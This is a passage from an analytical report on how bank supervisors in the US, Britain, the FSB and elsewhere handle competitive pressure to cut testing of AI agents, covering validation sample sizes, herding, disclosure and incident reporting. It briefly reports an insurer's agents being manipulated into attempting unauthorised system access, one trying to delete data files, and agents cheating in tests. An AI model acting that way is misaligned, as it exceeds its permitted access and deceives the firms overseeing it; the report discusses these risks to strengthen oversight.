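A bank that wants to use an AI agent has to decide how much testing is enough. If a competitor launches a similar agent after less testing, the bank has a reason to cut its own tests short. In 2026, supervisors in several countries issued guidance on AI or defended their existing guidance. These texts differ in scope and in how binding they are, but each can be judged by whether it would stop a bank from relaxing its testing because a rival has.

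### How banks test models and agents

Before a bank relies on a model, staff who did not build it *validate* it by checking that its logic makes sense and comparing its results with what happened. After launch, the bank *monitors* the model to see whether it still works as conditions change. Both steps depend on *independent challenge*, meaning that the people checking the model know enough to find its faults and have the authority to block it. UBS had such staff before 2008, but its trading desks pressed them for quick, favourable decisions.

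This process suits a model that produces numbers. Suppose a credit model predicts that 2 percent of 10,000 borrowers will default. The bank expects about 200 defaults. Chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than 30, so 300 defaults would show that the model is wrong.

An agent that handles complaints takes actions, so somebody has to define what counts as a mistake and then read the cases. Suppose a bank's policy allows at most one wrong refund per 1,000 cases. If the agent makes no mistakes in a test of 3,000 cases, the bank can be about 95 percent confident that it meets the limit. If the agent makes none in 300 cases, the bank can be equally confident only that the error rate is below about one in 100, which is ten times the limit.

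At ten minutes a case, one reviewer needs about 67 working days for the longer test and 7 for the shorter. If a rival launched its agent after testing it on 300 cases, a bank could save three months of one reviewer's time by doing the same, and could truthfully tell its board that the agent had passed.

A finished test can also go out of date. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The FSB warned that outside suppliers may change the models behind their AI systems without adequate notice. A bank would then be using a system it had not tested. The FSB also noted that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, and that some errors may appear only after launch.

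A bank can limit the harm an agent might do while testing continues. Nagaraj and Lee adapt banks' formula for expected loan losses, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by the agent's "blast radius", or how much it can affect. If an agent handles 10,000 cases a day and makes one wrong refund per 1,000 cases, each costing $200, the expected loss is $2,000 a day. Limiting the agent to 1,000 cases a day cuts the expected loss to $200, even if its error rate stays the same. A bank that fears falling behind could launch at this smaller scale and keep testing, provided that no single case could cause a large loss.

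### The United States leaves agents out

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the model risk guidance that US banks had used since 2011. The OCC issued the new text as Bulletin 2026-13 and the Fed as SR 26-2. It covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern models, including those they buy, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

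This is a fair reason not to prescribe particular tests, since a test designed for this year's agents may be of little use for next year's. It is a weaker reason to leave agents out altogether, because independent validation does not depend on a particular technology, and rapid change makes a bank more likely to deploy something it doesn't understand.

The agencies' definition of a model also fits agents poorly. They define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. For example, a bank's credit model might estimate a customer's chance of default at 3 percent, and an agent might then write to the customer, offer a loan and open the account. The guidance covers the credit model but not the agent that acts on its estimate.

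The agencies said that banks would face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance, even for the models it does cover. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden". Such a rule adds no penalty for deploying early in the two-firm race, so both firms still do. The bank in the example could cut its test from 3,000 cases to 300 without departing from the guidance, and could do the same with a credit model without being criticised. Large banks reduced their leveraged lending after 2014 only once they knew what examiners would object to, but here the agencies have ruled out objections in advance.

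The agencies may have done little more than describe the law, since guidance is not binding and the earlier leveraged lending guidance had run into trouble because examiners treated it as a rule. Agents left out of the guidance are still subject to a bank's own governance and to the general requirement that banks operate safely. An examiner who finds an agent paying out wrong refunds can still object, but has to show that the practice is unsafe, which is much harder before a loss has occurred.

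In April the agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", asking in particular about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects views before the agencies draft any guidance. The 2006 mortgage guidance took about ten months from draft to final text, so even if the agencies issued the request promptly, banks would have to set their own tests for some time.

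Examiners may be stricter in private. In October 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. Private pressure can restrain the bank that receives it, but it does less to reassure that bank about its competitors, because the bank cannot see what examiners have asked of them.

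In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, nearly all from US states, asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. They warned that AI could threaten the financial system, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). They wanted federal oversight of safety testing, consistent performance benchmarks, and public findings after incidents, and they asked Congress not to override state laws. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) contrasted the attorneys general with the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

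The attorneys general aimed their proposals at the companies that develop AI. Common benchmarks would still help a bank choose a model, since Gray Swan found large differences in how often agents cheat. But they would not show how long the bank should test an agent on its own customers' complaints, which is the decision a rival's launch is likely to affect.

### Britain relies on general principles

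In 2023 the Bank of England issued principles on model risk management for banks. The principles apply to models regardless of the technology they use, and the Bank deliberately included factors relevant to AI. They therefore already covered agents when Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism on April 1, 2026, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She mainly argued that the Bank was already acting. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, had made AI one of its supervisory priorities for the year. The Bank also planned to build on the 2023 principles, using examples of good practice from its dealings with firms. It had run surveys and roundtables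 and set up a consortium with the FCA to study AI risks.

Much of this work is gathering information and giving advice. The principles date from before banks began deploying agents, so the committee's criticism is partly right about the rules, though less so about the Bank's monitoring. Breeden also noted that the industry had welcomed the Bank's flexible approach. That is weak evidence that the approach works, because firms can welcome rules simply for being easy to meet.

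Breeden added that, on the evidence so far, financial firms had not adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, although she warned that the risks could grow quickly. Evidence of systemic risk is a reasonable basis for deciding when to protect the financial system. But a single bank can exceed its own risk tolerance long before its agents threaten anyone else, and a supervisor who waits for signs of systemic risk will miss that.

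The British principles would make it harder for a bank to cut its test from 3,000 cases to 300. A supervisor could cite the published principles when asking who approved the change and whether independent staff agreed. But the principles focus on outcomes, so each bank decides what evidence is enough. If two banks choose different tests and can defend them, the more careful bank may still lose business to the other.

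In October 2025 the PRA also held two meetings with chief risk officers from some of the largest firms it supervises, where it explained its thinking on risk appetite, independent validation and continued monitoring of AI. Each risk officer could then tell colleagues that competitors had heard the same message. This assurance helps only if each bank would prefer to wait to deploy AI agents when its rivals also wait.

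### Who answers for an agent

UK financial regulation makes individual managers responsible for particular parts of a firm's business. This could weaken reputational herding, because a manager who signed the approval cannot share the blame as easily.

In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of AI's long-term effects on retail finance. According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026), its central message was that AI was moving from a back-office tool to a more autonomous part of how firms deliver regulated services. The review also identified a risk that the regulator might be unable to find a person responsible for an AI system's decisions.

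Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that the problem lies in the design of the rules, which are based on the assumption that the people running a business can foresee and control its risks. With an agent, the user sets the goal but the agent chooses how to reach it, and much of the relevant knowledge stays with the developer or other companies in the supply chain. They want regulation to cover those companies too, while the bank keeps the main responsibility. They also argue that supervision after the fact is a poor way to manage risks from autonomous AI. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research, though extending regulation to suppliers does not obviously serve its interests.

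This argument is strongest for actions that nobody could have predicted and much weaker for a decision to cut testing. A manager may be unable to foresee which customer an agent will wrongly refund, but can easily foresee that testing a tenth as many cases will miss more errors. A regulator could therefore hold the manager responsible for the launch even if the agent's behaviour came as a surprise.

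Another common safeguard is to have a person approve each action. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech to central bankers, Breeden said that relying on human approval for everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic". She added that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents and that more sophisticated ways of assigning responsibility might be needed.

Having a person approve every case an AI agent handles is expensive. If an agent handles 10,000 complaints a day and a person spends two minutes checking each one, the bank needs about 44 people. One employee could check the riskiest 2 percent. Checking only those cases would save the bank a great deal of money and may also be safer, because people who approve thousands of routine cases tend to stop reading them carefully.

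However, competitive pressure can also lead banks to loosen selective approval. A bank might start by requiring a person to approve every refund above $200, then raise the threshold to $1,000 when a rival advertises faster service. The agent would still have passed the same test, so supervisors who want to know whether a bank has relaxed its controls would have to watch these thresholds as well as the agent's original approval.

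### International practices and supervised trials

The FSB published the final version of its report on October 15, 2026. It contains 12 practices, four on how a firm governs AI overall and eight on managing each AI system from design onward. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB revised the draft to say more about agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. One of the report's case studies concerns a large life insurer, which found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer discovered these problems before the agents could do any harm.

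Several of the practices would help counter the pressure to hurry. In its June draft, the FSB advised boards to consider AI when they set their risk appetite, and suggested that they might prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. It wanted the staff who test and audit AI to be independent of those who develop it. It also suggested approving systems in stages, starting with supervised experiments, then pilots.

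The FSB describes large international banks that keep a central inventory of their AI systems, showing each system's purpose, risk rating and approvals. Some banks also "certify" individual agents for use within set boundaries and record which tools each one can reach. These records could help an examiner find agents working outside their permitted scope.

But banks are free to ignore all 12 practices. The FSB called them a "menu" in the draft and stressed that they were neither an international standard nor an attempt to influence firms' business decisions. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* raises the possibility that supervisors will judge banks against them anyway. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) (2026), which represents large financial firms, asked the FSB not to let the practices become prescriptive. If supervisors did judge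 banks against them, banks would have more reason to keep independent checks, though they could still choose how many cases to test.

The FSB notes that firms adopt AI partly to improve their competitive position. It also suggests that they consider the risks of not adopting it, such as being less able to detect fraud. This is sensible because a bank with outdated fraud detection may be taking a larger risk than one with an imperfect agent. But a business team in a hurry could cite the same advice to overrule the bank's risk staff. The bank could prevent this by requiring the team to identify the specific loss that waiting would cause and estimate its size, rather than just point out that rivals have an agent.

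The FSB is also not cautious enough about one of its examples, that some large financial groups have set concrete targets for AI adoption, including measures of productivity and cost. A board can use targets to check whether its spending is producing results, but targets can also conflict with a firm's risk appetite, as they did at UBS. A bank that rewards managers for deploying agents needs an equally firm measure of whether those agents met its testing standards.

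The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and bank supervisor, has worked with the industry on more detailed guidance. In 2023 it convened Project MindForge, a group of financial firms, technology companies and consultants. The group published a paper on the risks and opportunities of generative AI that November and a toolkit for managing AI risk in March 2026. The toolkit gives banks practical help with their controls, but a bank can still relax those controls under pressure.

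Since 2024, Hong Kong's monetary authority has given participating banks supervisory advice, technical support and computing power to test generative AI in a controlled setting. This could reduce the pressure to deploy early by making careful testing faster. In the original example, a firm that waited lost 5 to its rival, while a firm that deployed early had an expected loss of 3 from failures. If faster testing reduced the loss from waiting to 2, each firm would do better to wait whatever its rival did. This would work only if the trials shortened the delay without making the tests less thorough, and no published result shows whether they have.

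### Copying a rival and acting alike

Supervisors often use "herding" both for firms adopting agents because others have and for correlated agent behaviour, in which agents at different firms act alike once they are running. Either problem can occur without the other. Twenty banks might each have a good reason to adopt an agent and all choose the same model without copying one another, but their agents may still fail together. Banks might also rush to copy one another but choose very different agents, which would fail at different times.

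A bank's own tests can't reveal the second problem, which is that agents at many banks may fail together. Suppose 20 banks each have an agent that fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, five or more agents will fail on the same day about once in 2,000 years. Now suppose half of each agent's failures come from a fault in a model they all share. All 20 will fail together on about one day in 200, or nearly twice a year. In both cases, each bank sees a failure rate of about 1 percent, so its validation staff have no reason to object.

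In financial markets, agents that act alike can also make a fall in prices worse. Suppose ten firms' agents each sell an asset once its price has fallen by a certain amount, and each firm's sales lower the price by one more percentage point. If every agent sells after a fall of 5 percent, a 5 percent fall becomes 15 percent. If the agents sell at 5, 7, 9 percent and so on, the first firm's sales bring the fall to 6 percent and no other firm sells.

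Experiments so far on whether AI agents herd are fairly reassuring for one kind of market. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models the same kind of task that economists had earlier given to human traders. Each participant had some private information about an asset's value and could see how others had traded. The AI agents relied mostly on their private information and made more rational decisions than people had. On this evidence, AI trading advice might lead to fewer price bubbles caused by traders following the crowd.

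The researchers could still induce the agents to herd when following others was the best choice, by explicitly telling them to maximise profit. A firm's instructions to its agent may therefore matter as much as the model it buys. The agents also showed some human biases.

These results leave out much of the danger from shared models. Each agent in the experiment had its own information, so ignoring the crowd led to varied decisions. In practice, agents at several firms may read the same news and prices. If they also run on the same model, they may all sell at once even while ignoring one another. Lee's later work with Nagaraj deals with this common exposure. It adds that agents could become dependent on one another even without a shared fault, if they defer more to other agents when conditions are difficult. Using a variety of models would not entirely prevent that.

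Central banks are now running their own simulations. In Project Logos, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (a bank owned by central banks) observe agents built on language models in a simulated financial market. They want to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden said the work could also explore remedies, such as giving agents objectives that take account of public policy. She reported no findings in her June speech, so Project Logos does not yet show how likely herding is or which remedies work. Its results will depend on which models the researchers use, and may need updating as firms adopt new ones.

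### Matching the tool to the problem

Because the two problems have different causes, a supervisor can deal with one and leave the other untouched.

| Supervisory tool | A bank that cuts testing to keep up | Agents that act alike |
|---|---|---|
| Validation by each bank | Helps if supervisors enforce it | Misses the problem |
| One minimum test for all banks | Removes much of the gain from hurrying | Little effect, and could make it worse |
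| A named manager responsible for the launch | Makes hurrying riskier for the person who decides | Little effect |
| A market-wide trading halt | No direct effect | Limits losses once trading goes wrong |
| Simulations and stress tests across firms | Little effect | Can reveal the problem in advance |
| Less reliance on any one model | No direct effect | Reduces the cause |

None of the guidance from the United States, Britain or the FSB sets a minimum test for agents, although such a test would do the most to stop a bank from relaxing its standards because a rival has. Supervisors could require each bank to set an error limit before testing an agent, run enough cases to show that the agent meets it, and report and explain any later change to the limit, such as an increase soon after a competitor's launch. The number of cases could vary by agent, and banks could still choose different limits,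 but a perfect score on too few cases would no longer be sufficient.

The tool Breeden discussed most directly for agents that act alike was a trading halt. She raised the idea of "circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. In the example of the ten firms, a halt after a fall of 8 percent would prevent the remaining sales and give people time to examine the agents, but it would not reverse the trades already made. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when no review can intercept an irreversible action in time, monitoring and intervention cannot replace measures that prevent the action. A payment that leaves the banking system within seconds may be such a case.

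They therefore recommend limiting firms' shared dependence on any single model before trouble starts. A bank has little reason to do this by itself. If 19 of its 20 competitors use the best model, a bank that chooses a different one may get a worse agent, while most of the benefit of variety goes to others. Nagaraj and Lee find a similar incentive problem with cyberattacks, where firms spend too little on prevention because they don't count the harm that spreads to other firms.

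Britain has a legal regime for supervising suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to bring the major AI and cloud companies into it by the end of 2026. In her April reply, Breeden said the government had not yet designated any supplier but was gathering evidence to decide. This supervision could make an outage at a large AI company less likely or less damaging, but it would do less about the risk that agents working normally all sell at once.

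The committee also asked for stress tests specifically for AI-driven market shocks. The Bank agreed that stress testing was useful and was preparing AI scenarios for its wider exercises, but it did not promise a separate test. A useful test would have to show every firm's agents the same falling prices and let them respond to one another. Testing each agent alone would miss the extra sales that turn a 5 percent fall into a 15 percent fall.

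A minimum test for all banks could worsen the problem of banks relying on the same models. If only two models could pass, 20 banks might all run their agents on those two. Supervisors could reduce this danger by testing each bank's whole system, including its limits on access and payments, so that a weaker model with tighter controls could also pass.

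## Disclosure: adoption rankings, company reports and incident reports

A bank can usually see that a rival has launched an AI agent, but not how long the rival tested it or whether the rival's risk staff agreed to the launch. News of launches therefore tends to add to the pressure without giving a hesitant bank any reason to think its worries were mistaken. Each launch raises the number of adopters, which drives the bandwagons in Rosenkopf and Abrahamson's model.

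Information about testing could reduce the pressure to deploy early, depending on what causes that pressure. A bank in an informational cascade would learn whether the others had good evidence. A bank that would wait if its rivals did could check that they were still testing. In the two-firm race, where deploying early is the better choice whatever the rival does, information helps only if somebody acts on it. A firm that deploys early in that race takes business worth 5 from its rival and bears an expected failure cost of 3. If more than two-fifths of the customers who would have switched stay with the rival because they learn that the agent is barely tested, the firm gains less than 3 and is better off waiting.

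### Rankings of banks

The research company Evident (2026) ranks 50 large banks each year on more than 70 indicators, using only public data. AI staff and training count for 45 percent of a bank's score, and research, patents and investments for 30 percent. Openness about responsible AI counts for 10 percent. The remaining 15 percent is for "leadership", meaning what the bank and its executives tell the public about AI. Finextra's *Which banks are leading the AI adoption race in late 2025?* (2025) says the leadership score covers executive sponsorship and "positive positioning" of AI in reports and announcements.

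A bank can earn some credit for caution, since the index counts staff who manage model risk and gives higher scores to banks that publish more about their safeguards. But none of the listed groups of indicators covers test results, failures or decisions to delay. Suppose two banks with one reviewer each develop the same complaints agent, and one tests it on 300 cases while the other tests it on 3,000. The first bank can announce its agent about three months sooner. If the announcement raises its leadership score by 20 points out of 100, its total score rises by 3 points.

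Commonwealth Bank's record shows that failures have little effect on the ranking. In August 2025 the bank reversed the job cuts it had based on its voice bot. Seven weeks later it rose one place to fourth in the 2025 index, though Evident may have gathered its data before the reversal. In October 2026 the bank was still fourth overall, and second for transparency.

A ranking also measures banks against each other, so a bank can improve and still fall. This may have happened to HSBC, which fell from eighth to eleventh in 2026, a year in which Evident found AI deployment moving almost three times faster than before. *UBS only European bank in AI adoption top 10* (Mealha, 2026) reported that HSBC's fall left one European bank in the top ten. Banks that do well advertise the result. In a press release, the chief executive of RBC, the Canadian bank in third place, called its position proof that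 its investment in AI "creates real competitive advantage" (RBC, 2026).

There is no evidence that any bank has shortened a test to move up the ranking. A bank can also rank high without much publicity, as Capital One did when it came second overall but 40th for leadership. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) found that the 50 banks announced 93 new uses of AI in the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, but that agents were spreading to more banks "rather than into more ambitious territory". The ranking probably encourages banks to hire and make announcements more than it encourages them to launch dangerous agents.

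### Promises to investors

A public promise of savings can create pressure even at a bank with no close rival. In 2025, JPMorgan told investors that AI could help it cut at least 10 percent of its staff in several divisions (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2025, *Here's the 2025 Evident AI Index*). RBC, one of only seven banks in the index with a target for its financial return from AI, aimed for 700 million to 1 billion Canadian dollars by 2027. Evident's researchers wrote that banks' promises to investors create "even more pressure" to prove they can get AI tools into production, American Banker reported.

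In the two-firm race, a promise to investors can change a firm's decision. Suppose that deploying early wins a firm only 2 of its rival's business and still carries an expected failure cost of 3. If the rival waits, the firm earns 10 by waiting and 9 by deploying. If the rival deploys, the firm earns 8 by waiting and 7 by deploying, so it waits in both cases. Now suppose the agent and the competition are unchanged, but the firm has promised investors savings from the agent by a set date, and missing that date would cost it 2. Waiting then earns 8 or 6, while deploying still earns 9 or 7, so the firm deploys.

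Many banks hesitate to publish their AI results because of competitors and regulators, Evident co-founder Alexandra Mousavizadeh said, according to Finadium's *Evident*. She wanted more open reporting to create "industry-wide momentum". Reports of disappointing results could slow that momentum, but banks choose what to publish and have little reason to volunteer a failure.

### A model in which knowledge raises the risk

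*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and reaches a surprising result about what competitors should know. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

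A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The table gives the winner's safety level for *n* teams and the chance of disaster in two examples with two teams.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Disaster risk if *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Disaster risk if *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
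|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | *μ* / (*en*) | 0 percent | 50 percent |
| Only their own ability, *x* | *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1) | 33 percent | 78 percent |
| Everyone's ability | lead over the runner-up / *e* | 42 percent | 67 percent |

In both examples, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. A team that knows only its own ability takes risks when that ability is low, and it can then win only if the other teams are weak too. When all abilities are public, a strong leader with a close rival also cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Making abilities public is usually more dangerous than letting each team know only its own, but in the second example it can be safer when teams don't mind losing very much and skill matters little compared with risk-taking.

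Evident's rankings of banks resemble public knowledge of ability because they score talent and research. In 2026, Evident wrote that "the race is tightening" behind the top banks. In the model, when enmity is 1, the leader's safety level halves if its advantage shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3.

The model fits developers better than firms that deploy agents. It has one prize, whereas several banks can launch similar agents and all keep most of their customers. A bank can also launch to a few customers first, which the model's teams cannot do. In the model, only the winner's precautions matter, but even the last bank to launch an agent can harm its customers. The model therefore leaves out the kind of danger seen at UBS and Citigroup, which took large risks while trying to catch up.

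The result also concerns knowledge of teams' abilities. Armstrong and colleagues did not examine what would happen if teams could see one another's safety levels before choosing their own. Their work is a reason to be wary of publishing who is ahead, but it doesn't settle whether banks should publish how they test.

### Risk warnings in annual reports

US public companies must describe the main risks of investing in them in Form 10-K, the annual report they file with the SEC. In the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, the share of companies that listed AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 58 percent in 2024 (Vien, 2025, *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*). The Conference Board (2025), a research group, put the share at 72 percent, based on reports available by mid-August 2025. Its later figure for 2025 was 83 percent (PR Newswire, 2026, *In the S&P 500,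 Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*).

These warnings are mostly general. Damage to reputation was the most common, cited by 38 percent of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20 percent, according to *Risk Factors* (2025), a post on a site for corporate lawyers. The SEC has no specific rules on AI disclosure, according to The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026). A bank could write that its AI systems "may make errors that harm our customers and our reputation", and this would be equally true whether the bank had tested its agent on 3,000 cases or not at all.

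The rise from 12 to 83 percent may partly reflect herding. The lawyer Andrew Lee writes in *What Corporate America Fears About AI* that companies draft these warnings defensively, often with their peers' warnings in mind. Once most companies mention AI, one that leaves it out may look careless, and its lawyers can protect it by adding a paragraph that resembles everyone else's. Investors learn little about the company's own AI risks from such a paragraph.

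More detail would help only if directors could check it. The Conference Board found that the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5 percent in 2021 to 2.7 percent in 2025. Disclosure can also mislead when a category is too broad. In Countrywide's filings, loans made under loosened standards still counted as "prime".

### SEC cases over exaggerated AI claims

Companies need not disclose many of their uses of AI, but what they tell investors must not be materially misleading. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases over false AI claims, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said it used clients' data and machine learning to choose investments when it lacked that ability. The two firms paid $400,000 in total.

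In January 2025 the SEC settled a case closer to AI agents with Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a system that took drive-through orders by voice. The SEC found that the company had said the system removed the need for people to take orders, when most orders needed human help.

Such cases can weaken a bandwagon. In the earlier example of five firms, the prospect of a penalty might have prevented the misleading announcement that set off the bandwagon. But the cases don't deter accurate announcements, and a bank that launches an untested agent is telling the truth if it says only that it has launched an agent. A rule against exaggeration could even encourage a bank that has already made a bold claim to rush the agent into use to make the claim true.

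### Incident reports under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some firms that deploy AI to report failures. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that evaluates whether a person is creditworthy, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). An agent that writes a bank's code or sorts routine complaints would usually fall outside this category.

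The main reporting duty falls on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit agent can therefore be a provider. The provider must report serious incidents to the authority that oversees AI systems in the country where they happened. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

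*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets a general deadline for reporting an incident of 15 days after the provider or the deploying firm becomes aware of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate the incident, assess the risk and correct the fault, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that hides the cause.

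Article 26 requires a bank that uses another company's high-risk system to monitor it and, after a serious incident, to inform first the provider and then the authorities. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* also describes the high-risk rules as covering firms that deploy AI as well as those that provide it.

These duties for deploying firms do not apply yet. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 26 is in the third. The published amending text does not change the wording of Article 26.

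It is less clear when the providers' duty takes effect. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and its original start date was August 2, 2026. But it covers systems that the postponed sections classify as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect on banks' credit agents before December 2027.

Where a report goes also depends on who built the system. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company that developed the model, and will receive serious incident reports about them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The AI Office therefore supervises a credit agent that an AI developer builds on its own model and sells to a bank, but a national authority normally supervises one that the bank builds on that model itself.

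Some banks may have to report less than this suggests. Under Article 73, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks to report major computer failures to their supervisors, so this limit could apply to them.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and accountability as aims of incident reporting. An authority that investigates a serious incident may well discover that a bank skipped its tests, but Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports, so rivals and customers would not find out. A bank files no report on an untested agent that has been lucky so far, or on one that pays 100 wrong refunds a day, because none of those refunds is a serious incident. The reporting deadline also starts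 only when somebody becomes aware of the failure, so a bank that watches its agents closely could report more incidents than a careless one.

### A record of each launch

A reader could not tell from any of these disclosures whether an agent had been tested. A bank could provide that information in a short record for every agent that deals with customers or moves money. The entries below are invented examples.

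| What the bank would disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Tests before launch | 3,000 cases with no wrong refunds, against a limit of one per 1,000 chosen before the test |
| Later changes | Test for new versions cut to 300 cases two weeks after a competitor's launch |
| Objections | Risk staff objected to two of the year's 14 launches, and the bank went ahead with one |
| Failures and near misses | 4 wrong refunds and 36 that staff stopped in time, out of 50,000 cases |

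A *near miss* is an error that a person or a control caught before it did harm. If a bank's controls catch nine errors in ten, it will have about nine near misses for each failure, so a worsening agent will show up in the near misses while failures are still rare. A bank that handles ten times as many complaints will make more mistakes even with the same agent, so the number of cases matters when comparing error counts.

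With such records, outsiders would have known more about some of the earlier cases. An entry for Commonwealth Bank's voice bot would have shown whether the bank had tried running its phone lines with 45 fewer people. A record of the launches that the former banker described to American Banker would have shown whether they went ahead without the usual tests.

The records could also spread low standards. If most banks disclosed tests of 300 cases, a bank that planned to run 3,000 might conclude that it was being too careful. Lawyers already compare risk warnings this way. Disclosure works best when most banks are careful or when customers punish careless ones, and neither is certain for AI agents.

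### Whether firms would stop recording objections

A risk officer's written objection can become evidence in a lawsuit, as John McMurray's emails did at Countrywide. If a bank also had to publish the number of objections it overruled, its executives would have another reason to settle disagreements by telephone rather than in writing. The published total would fall while the risks stayed the same, and investigators would lose some of the best evidence of what a firm knew.

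Supervisors could reduce this problem by requiring the head of risk to record approval, approval with conditions or an objection for every launch. A launch without any of these would be a breach, so nobody could protect themselves by staying silent. A bank could still appoint a head of risk who approves everything, so 40 launches without an objection might be the result of either thorough testing or timid staff. Comparing the launch record with the agents' later failures would help to show which.

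Near misses need different treatment, because staff who expect blame will not report them. In US aviation, pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A bank supervisor could agree not to punish a near miss that a bank reports quickly, while still punishing a bank that hides one. This protection would not cover a launch that the risk staff had opposed, since that is a deliberate decision.

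### What attackers could learn

Some details would be dangerous to publish. If the life insurer in the FSB's report had published how to manipulate its agents before fixing the fault, it would have given criminals instructions. Software companies face the same problem with security flaws, and researchers who find a flaw usually give the company time to prepare a fix before publishing the details.

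Attackers learn much less from the size of a test, but if they read that one bank tested its agent on 3,000 cases and another on 300, they know to try the second bank first. This mainly harms banks that tested too little, and they can avoid the harm by testing more.

### Confidential reports to a supervisor

A bank could give its full records to its supervisor and publish nothing. It would be more candid than in a public report, attackers would learn less, and the supervisor could compare many banks and ask about odd changes, such as a test that shrank just after a rival's launch. These advantages make confidential reporting the better choice for near misses and security faults.

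Secrecy creates two serious problems. A bank would get no assurance about its competitors, because it could not see their records or the supervisor's response to them. The arrangement also depends on a supervisor willing to act, because nobody else can object if a lenient supervisor holds the only copy of the evidence. The Office of Thrift Supervision was not willing to act in Washington Mutual's case.

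Supervisors could keep most of the benefits by publishing totals. They might report, for example, that 17 of 20 large banks tested their customer agents on at least 3,000 cases and that two launched an agent over an objection. This would reassure a bank that would wait if most of its rivals did. It would not stop a bank that gains by hurrying whatever the others do, since that bank would lose no customers over an anonymous total. Stopping it would require publishing the size of its test and the number of objections it overruled under its own name.

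## Coordination among firms: shared testing standards and insurance

Competing firms can also try to restrain one another directly. In the two-firm race described earlier, a promise to wait achieves nothing, because each firm still gains by breaking it. A deposit would work better. Each firm would give 2.5 to a neutral body and lose it if it deployed an agent that had not passed an agreed test. Losing the deposit, like paying a regulator's penalty of the same size, would outweigh the gain from deploying early, so both firms would test first and earn 10 each.

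Neither firm would want to sign alone, since it would earn 5 while its rival earned 12. The agreement should therefore take effect only once both have signed. Signing then earns a firm 10 instead of 7 if its rival also signs, and leaves it no worse off if the rival refuses. With twenty firms, requiring every signature lets a single firm block the agreement, but requiring only eighteen lets two firms stay outside and take business from the rest, as nonbanks did after the 2013 limits on leveraged lending.

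Somebody also has to check the test results and be able to keep the deposit. The main agreement on AI among UK financial firms has no such arrangement.

### The UK industry's shared guidance

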